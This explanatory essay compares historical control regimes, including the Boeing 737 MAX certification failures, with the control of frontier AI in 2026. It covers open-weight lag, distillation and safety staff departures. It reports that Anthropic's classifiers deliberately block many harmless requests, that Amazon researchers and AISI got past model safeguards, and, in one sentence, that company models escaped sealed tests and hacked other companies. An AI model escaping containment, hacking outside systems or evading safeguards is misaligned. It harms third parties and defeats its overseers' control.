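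The system has received more than two million reports, but nobody can count the crashes it has prevented, so its contribution is plausible but unproven. Reports and data also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. *What We've Learned About the Deadly Crash Over the Potomac* (Fallows, 2026) calls it the deadliest US airline crash since 2001. The NTSB then found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport, including 85 when they had come extremely close. The FAA had this data before the collision but had not acted on it.

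When the FAA finds a dangerous defect, it can order every American operator of that aircraft to repair it, and foreign regulators usually follow. The Boeing 737's rudder is some of the most direct evidence that these orders work, and it also shows how long a fix can take. A 737 crashed in Colorado in 1991, killing 25 people, and the NTSB could not explain it. Another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. In 1996 the crew of a third 737 briefly lost control but landed safely, and could describe what had happened. By 1999 investigators had concluded that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the opposite way to the pilot's command. The FAA ordered a redesigned system in 2002, and no 737 has crashed from that fault since.

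Airlines have a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Passengers who are afraid of flying can stay at home, so a crash at one airline may hurt them all. Passenger numbers fell in 2001 and 2002, after the September 11 attacks, though there was also a recession. The evidence that ordinary crashes cost airlines much is weaker. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that shareholders in an American airline lost on average only about 1% of its value after a serious accident, far less than the harm the accident did. A manufacturer can lose much more. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing over $20 billion, but the risk of such a loss had not stopped it from selling an unsafe aircraft.

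### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA must approve the design of every new airliner, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. For more than 50 years the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives two reasons: the FAA has limited staff, and a manufacturer's engineers know their product best. Manufacturers can also pay specialists more than the federal government can, so it is hard for the FAA to hire people who can check the work independently.

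In 2005 the FAA expanded the practice by letting a manufacturer run a whole certification unit and choose its members. Previously, the FAA had appointed individual engineers at a company and dealt with them directly. Boeing's unit grew to about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

The FAA was supposed to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and examine new or critical ones itself. But it relied heavily on Boeing to identify the new or critical designs, much as American export officials relied on exporters to identify their customers.

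The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was the latest version of an aircraft it had first approved 50 years earlier. The MAX's larger engines could make its nose pitch up in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force an otherwise sound aircraft into a dive.

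Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without new simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was needed. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that at low speeds it could move the tail surface about four times as far as the original design allowed. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about this change.

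Some Boeing employees knew enough about MCAS to worry. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House inquiry. Members of Boeing's certification unit raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them to the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a November 2016 internal survey, 39% of the unit's members said they had experienced "undue pressure".

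### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but did not mention that the crew had used the switches to stop MCAS. Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

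This was a failure of reporting as well as design, since one more line in the log might have saved the second crew. The FAA then issued an emergency order telling pilots how to respond to such a dive, but the order did not mention MCAS by name. A few weeks later the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on one. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same sequence, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March.

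The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, came close to attributing all of this to delegation. It blamed Boeing's secrecy and an FAA that the industry had captured. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This finding is in some ways more worrying than the committee's. The auditors also found that members of Boeing's certification unit were not independent enough.

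Poor maintenance at Lion Air contributed to the first crash, and crews with more relevant training might have saved both aircraft. But delegation explains why so few people outside Boeing could notice the danger. In a survey that the House committee quotes, 54% of staff in the FAA's certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence was affecting safety.

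This was internal decay, mainly a loss of independence, and it happened during the airlines' safest decade up to then. It did not show in the falling death rate because most flights still used older designs that regulators and pilots understood well.

### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each member of a company's certification unit and can fine managers who interfere with them.

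Problems in Boeing's factories persisted after the law passed. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Factory workers had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded the work or put back the four bolts that held the panel in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month.

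*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) recounts that the FAA took over issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate in 2019. The aircraft in this accident left the factory in late 2023, so a government inspector had signed its certificate. The accident is nevertheless often cited as further proof that Boeing should not certify its own aircraft. A final inspection could not easily reveal missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall, whoever carried it out.

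The FAA later ran something close to an experiment on delegation. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks and issued the rest itself. The FAA (2026) reported that the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings over eight months, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026. By then the FAA had raised the monthly production limit to 47. It argues that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, which is when someone might have noticed the missing bolts.

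This is evidence for delegation, but it has limits. Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and had strong reason to be careful while the FAA was comparing results. And according to Airways magazine, these certificates cover individual aircraft after production, whereas the fault in MCAS was in its design.

The FAA has kept more of the design review for itself. When it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, alerts and other safety-critical areas. The review took almost ten years, partly because Boeing had to redesign the system that keeps ice off the engines. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing's new 737 production line must also pass an FAA audit before it can deliver any aircraft.

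The general case for delegation is strong too. Regulators in other countries also delegate, and American manufacturers' employees did certification work throughout the 50 years in which flying became 39 times safer. If the FAA did everything itself, it would need thousands more engineers, many of whom would know less about the aircraft than the people they were checking. But the MAX suggests that the regulator must at least keep enough expertise to recognise when a company has told it too little. Two of the auditors' 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to old designs.

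### Crashes that investigators can learn from

In November 2026 the journalist and pilot James Fallows suggested in the New York Times Magazine that the foundation of American air safety "may be cracking". The NTSB said the article sensationalised tragedies, a rare public rebuke according to *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026). By coincidence, flights were grounded nationwide the day after the article appeared (Ryan, Hunt and colleagues, 2026, *Pilot and journalist says fault lines beginning to show*). Death figures can't settle the dispute, because crashes are too rare to show a change quickly.

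Investigators once had far more crashes to learn from. Ask the Pilot counts 27 in 1985, or about one every two weeks. Crashes were impossible to hide, and they left wreckage and flight recorders to examine. Each was terrible but killed at most a few hundred people, so society survived to apply the lessons. As crashes became rare, the industry turned to studying near misses and routine flight data.

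When people mean to cause harm, though, a safety measure adopted after one attack can help the next attacker. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors built to withstand forced entry. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

Some harms from AI meet the same conditions as air crashes. If a coding agent deletes a company's files, or a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug, the damage is usually limited, somebody may notice, and similar cases will probably follow. Fraud and hacking with AI are frequent enough to study, but victims often keep quiet, and investigators may be unable to tell whether AI was involved. Biased advice could reach millions of people without any single event to investigate, as Practice Fusion's opioid alert did for about three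 years. An engineered pandemic, or a highly capable system that escaped human control, doesn't meet the most important condition, because society might not survive the first case well enough to learn from it. People would have to learn about those dangers from near misses and deliberate tests.

AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. Investigators needed eight years to explain the first 737 rudder crash, which was acceptable because airlines were still flying the same model. An AI company with a new model every six months would have replaced its leading model 16 times over those eight years. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user within hours, which nobody can do for an open-weight model. By comparison, airlines took years to replace all the 737 rudder systems.

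## Frontier AI: who controls it and how long the control has lasted

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the most capable AI models on sale in December 2026. They also decide who may use those models, so the competent minority and its main gatekeepers are largely the same people. The FAA never delegated that much authority to Boeing. Inside each company, safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and write the reports meant to justify a release.

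Two government institutes check some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Both institutes depend on the companies' cooperation, and neither can forbid a release. The Commerce Department itself acted in June 2026 as if it had that power.

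The outsiders who matter most are Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have trained most of the best open-weight models. China also has a gatekeeper in its internet regulator, whose filing system requires a security assessment. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, count more than 700 large models that had passed through this system by the end of 2025. But the review has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their best models.

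### How a company restricts a model

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withhold it, release it in stages, limit it to vetted users, or open it to everyone and block dangerous requests. Anthropic combined vetting with blocking in June 2026, when it released the same underlying model under two names. It gave a small number of trusted organisations that defend software against hackers access to Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger ones.

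Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how these safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for signs of hacking. If a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, because a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting past safeguards, often gets only slightly past them. If the margin of blocked harmless requests is wide enough, the intruder still can't reach anything dangerous. But the classifiers also interrupt honest programmers fixing bugs.

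The UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every model it has tested, but finding them is getting harder. For some kinds of harmful request, its experts reported a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

These controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, and publication can't be undone. Classifiers, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so people who run their own copy can leave them out. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires some businesses that sell access to it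 to sign a separate agreement, TechInformed reports, but criminals are unlikely to comply.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest open models. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A laptop can't run a model that large, but anyone who can rent three large servers could.

### Restricted models since 2019

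OpenAI first restricted a language model in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. That August, two recent computer science graduates published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was justified in relaxing the restriction, since the danger had proved small.

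The table lists later cases. Down to o1-preview, it compares general ability, and from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards it compares skill at hacking.

| Controlled model | Announced | Comparable open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | The graduates' version, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
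| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, about September 2026, or Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 5 to 7 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 5 months |

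Some of these matches are rough. BLOOM was as large as GPT-3 but weaker on many tests, so the true gap may be longer than 25 months. People also disagree about which model first matched Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scored six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so its score would match the frontier of January or February, slightly before Mythos Preview.

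Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a gap of about six months that has lasted for several years. This is a fair description of the period since early 2025, though it does not fit the GPT-4 row. Since early 2025 the laboratories have usually kept the newest abilities to themselves, but they have kept hardly any particular ability for much longer than half a year, and five months is about a fiftieth of a work generation.

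### From Project Glasswing to GPT-5.6

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic did not expect the advantage to last, and wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear progress in finding them.

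Within weeks, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised people had bypassed the vetting and gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order called this framework voluntary and created no licensing requirement. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

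According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips.

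The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models on the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write it. Anthropic had a strong reason to play down the finding, but if its tests were sound, the order did not keep this ability from anyone.

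Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless work. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

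On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77*, so the restriction lasted 13 days.

In early August the government completed its framework for reviewing models but kept the text secret. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework left out open-weight models at first. Officials planned to add them once they reached the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety. Even then, an American review could do little about a model that a Chinese company had already published.

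Critics on the right and left said the government was now licensing models while denying it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, described an involuntary approval system, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the same complaint. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had set no thresholds for when a model is too dangerous and had acted only after release. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had not hired the experts needed for such reviews, according to PYMNTS.

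Khan worked for the other party, but the June order supports the complaint. An experienced regulator would probably have known that a company cannot sort its users by nationality in an afternoon. The mistake reflected inexperience more than decay, though, because the regime was only days old and had no earlier standard to compare it with.

The withdrawal may also have encouraged users to switch to Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, which Graylin and Rosenwasser consider a deliberate reply. Z.ai may have chosen the date, but it must have trained the model well before the withdrawal. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, so the withdrawal cannot explain it.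 They argue more convincingly that foreign governments and companies now know Washington can cut them off overnight, and that running a model themselves protects them from that.

### AISI's test of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most careful measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in a dangerous skill. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the most likely leaders among open-weight models, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

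It first gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suited experts with more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

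AISI then tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when new.

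AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested internally in 2025. The open models were also cheaper:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One long run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
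| One long run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though none might get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. (The costs use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its real costs may have differed.)

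AISI acknowledged several limits of the study. It did not tune the open models for best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled there, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep working through a long plan. The results cover only hacking, and AISI warned that they did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. The two ranges also overlap, and the 2026 range is based on two models. The lag probably shrank, but this evidence does not prove it.

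### Kimi K3 and its successor

On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint test that seemed to point the other way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's new model well behind the leading American ones. Besides the simulated network, the institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

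| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Both findings can be true, because when the leading models have just improved quickly, a model only a short time behind them can score much lower. Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that in April, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights about four months later. Mythos Preview's successors took over the network far more reliably, but an attacker using Kimi K3 can make repeated attempts.

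The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure everything those models could do. Most attackers could not do this, so they would have to choose between a stronger model that blocked hacking requests and a weaker one whose safeguards did not block them.

By the end of the year, open-weight models had made the jump that AISI had been unsure about in July. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 from June, though neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing the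 weights. Either Moonshot cut too little, or a model that is very good at programming can work out much of hacking by itself.

The lag in general ability is shorter still. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, put the average lag at four months for early 2026. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 53.

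People dispute whether the restrictions prevented much harm. Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available to everyone for over a month without much visible damage. But defenders had had about five months to repair software by then, so the comparison is weak evidence about a release in April. Later in October, there was a run of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

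### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Measurements of the lag usually start when a company announces a model, but its staff have it earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal model called Astra, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. On 7 August the company said Astra might be the first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed the release. GPT-6 Astra was public by late October. For part of the summer, OpenAI was therefore further ahead of open-weight models than tests of released models could show.

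This hidden lead may be growing. Companies now use their best models to develop the next ones, and over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July warning that some companies may be close to automating AI research entirely. If that happens, a company could improve its models quickly without releasing any of them. But a company earns little from a model it doesn't release, and its closest rivals are only months behind, so the pressure to release is strong. Public data can't show whether the lead is growing, because AISI's comparisons between open and closed models cover only released ones. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

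A growing internal lead would mean that fewer people control the most dangerous abilities, but it would not necessarily make control stronger. People could still misuse the open-weight models that already exist, and outside institutes would have less chance to examine what the laboratories were doing.

### Distillation

A company can also catch up by *distillation*, which means training its own model to imitate the answers of a rival's stronger model. It opens many accounts with the rival and collects answers to millions of questions. The stronger model's weights never leave the rival's servers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way.

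In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of collecting almost 29 million, according to the Center for AI Safety. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 words, they would total about 29 billion words. That is far less than the trillions of words used in a model's initial training, but plenty for the later stage in which developers teach it to solve problems.

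The US government took up the accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. In talks with the Americans that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Two senators have introduced a bill against it. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

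Moonshot would have had little time to train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left about 18 days to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot might have managed some late polishing in that time, but it could hardly have built most of the model's ability.

The Decoder saw some support for the accusation in Kimi K3's uneven results. A company that distils Claude would get many good answers about programming but few about hacking, which Anthropic's classifiers block, and Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than it was overall. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 a few months later, so Moonshot evidently had, or soon found, another way to develop that skill. Distillation probably speeds up diffusion, but stopping it would not restore a lead of a year or more.

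American officials also have commercial reasons to object to open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a critique of the campaign against open models, treats this as mainly an argument about trade.

### Departures, dismissals and revised promises

Diffusion is enough to explain the short lag, so the lag need not mean that the laboratories failed. But there are signs of internal decay at companies that have existed for much less than a work generation.

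Safety staff have left quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Both team leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it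 needs to.

On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

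Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, its remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an outside evaluator something awkward. Boeing's certification staff kept their worries about MCAS inside the company, and the FAA learned of them too late. The day before the dismissals, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had urged safety-minded people to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the remaining staff would be those who worry least about safety.

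Other evidence suggests that skill and concern have not disappeared. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, though by moving them from other teams. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked for the means to slow AI development. However, OpenAI and Anthropic found in the summer of 2026 that their own models had escaped from tests that were meant to be sealed and hacked into other companies.

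The companies have also loosened their written promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce that it was relaxing them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it stopped making that commitment unilaterally and promised to publish regular risk reports instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

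Frameworks can still constrain companies, as OpenAI's delay of Astra suggests. Kaplan's argument about the downsides of restraint could also justify Anthropic's relaxation. A pause by one company would achieve less if others caught up within months. But every competitor can reason the same way, and if they all do, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

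## What the cases have in common and what they predict for AI

Since early 2025, control over a particular AI ability has usually lasted about half a year. The shortest-lived of the historical cases, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, lasted four years. The table compares the six historical cases with frontier AI.

| What the regime guarded | Choke point | Guarded population | How long control held | Main route of failure | Recovery |
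|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, from other states | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Grew slowly, to 25–40 unarmed states that could build a bomb within a decade | US monopoly: 4 years. Fewer than ten holders at a time: 81 years so far | Slow diffusion, then changed interests of great powers | Rules tightened after 1974 and 1991, now under strain |
| Warheads, from accident and misuse | Physical custody | Shrank with the stockpile | No accidental detonation in 81 years, but serious lapses by 2007 | Internal decay | Mostly, after public embarrassment |
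| Fast computers and AI chips | A few supercomputer makers, now TSMC and ASML | Grew to include owners of office computers | Computers: until about 2000. AI chips: since 2022, with gaps | Diffusion and substitution | None for computers. Chip rules tightened in 2023 and 2026 |
| Strong encryption | A handful of American software firms | Grew from a few governments to every programmer | About 40 years | Diffusion, then justified relaxation | None, and little need for it |
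| Opioids | The doctor's prescription | Grew to several million dependent people | Until the mid-1990s | Internal decay, then substitution | Prescribing fell, deaths did not |
| Airliners | Licences and certificates | Flights quadrupled from 1970 to 2019 | Over 50 years, with improving safety | Internal decay at the FAA and Boeing | Largely, after 346 deaths |
| Frontier AI | Chips for training, much less for running a published model | Anyone who can rent three large servers | 4–7 months per ability | Diffusion | None for published models |

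### What predicts failure

A regime's age predicts very little about whether it will weaken. The nuclear treaty was weak at first and strongest in its third decade, CoCom was strictest when it was about 30, and flying has become safer for more than half a century. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause within three years of making it. Growth alone is also a poor predictor. Air travel became safer as it expanded, while the Air Force became careless with its warheads as their number fell.

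A physical choke point seems to matter much more. Bomb-makers needed large plants that took years to build, which gave other governments time to react. Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective regimes mostly focus on physical assets, because knowledge and software are far harder to govern. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, similarly argues that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on goods.

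Choke points become less effective as costs fall. Ordinary processors became so fast that the US government had to keep raising the performance limit on computer exports, and dealers could sell fentanyl, an opioid made without poppies. Nuclear weapons never became cheap, and later weapons projects took longer than early ones.

Gatekeepers' incentives explain much of the rest. An airline pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies with the passengers, and the director of the naval reactor programme serves for eight years, long enough to have to deal with the results of neglect. The doctors who prescribed OxyContin too freely bore little of the harm, and Boeing stood to lose money if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. AI companies' incentives are closer to Boeing's than to the pilot's, because they earn money by releasing models and most of the harm from misuse would fall on other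 people.

The cases also differ in what people could repair. Institutions usually recovered at least partly from internal decay: NNSA made Fogbank again, and Congress rewrote the rules for certifying aircraft. Hardly anyone has reversed diffusion once a capability was cheap and widespread. (South Africa and Libya did give up nuclear programmes, but they had bombs and centrifuges to hand over.)

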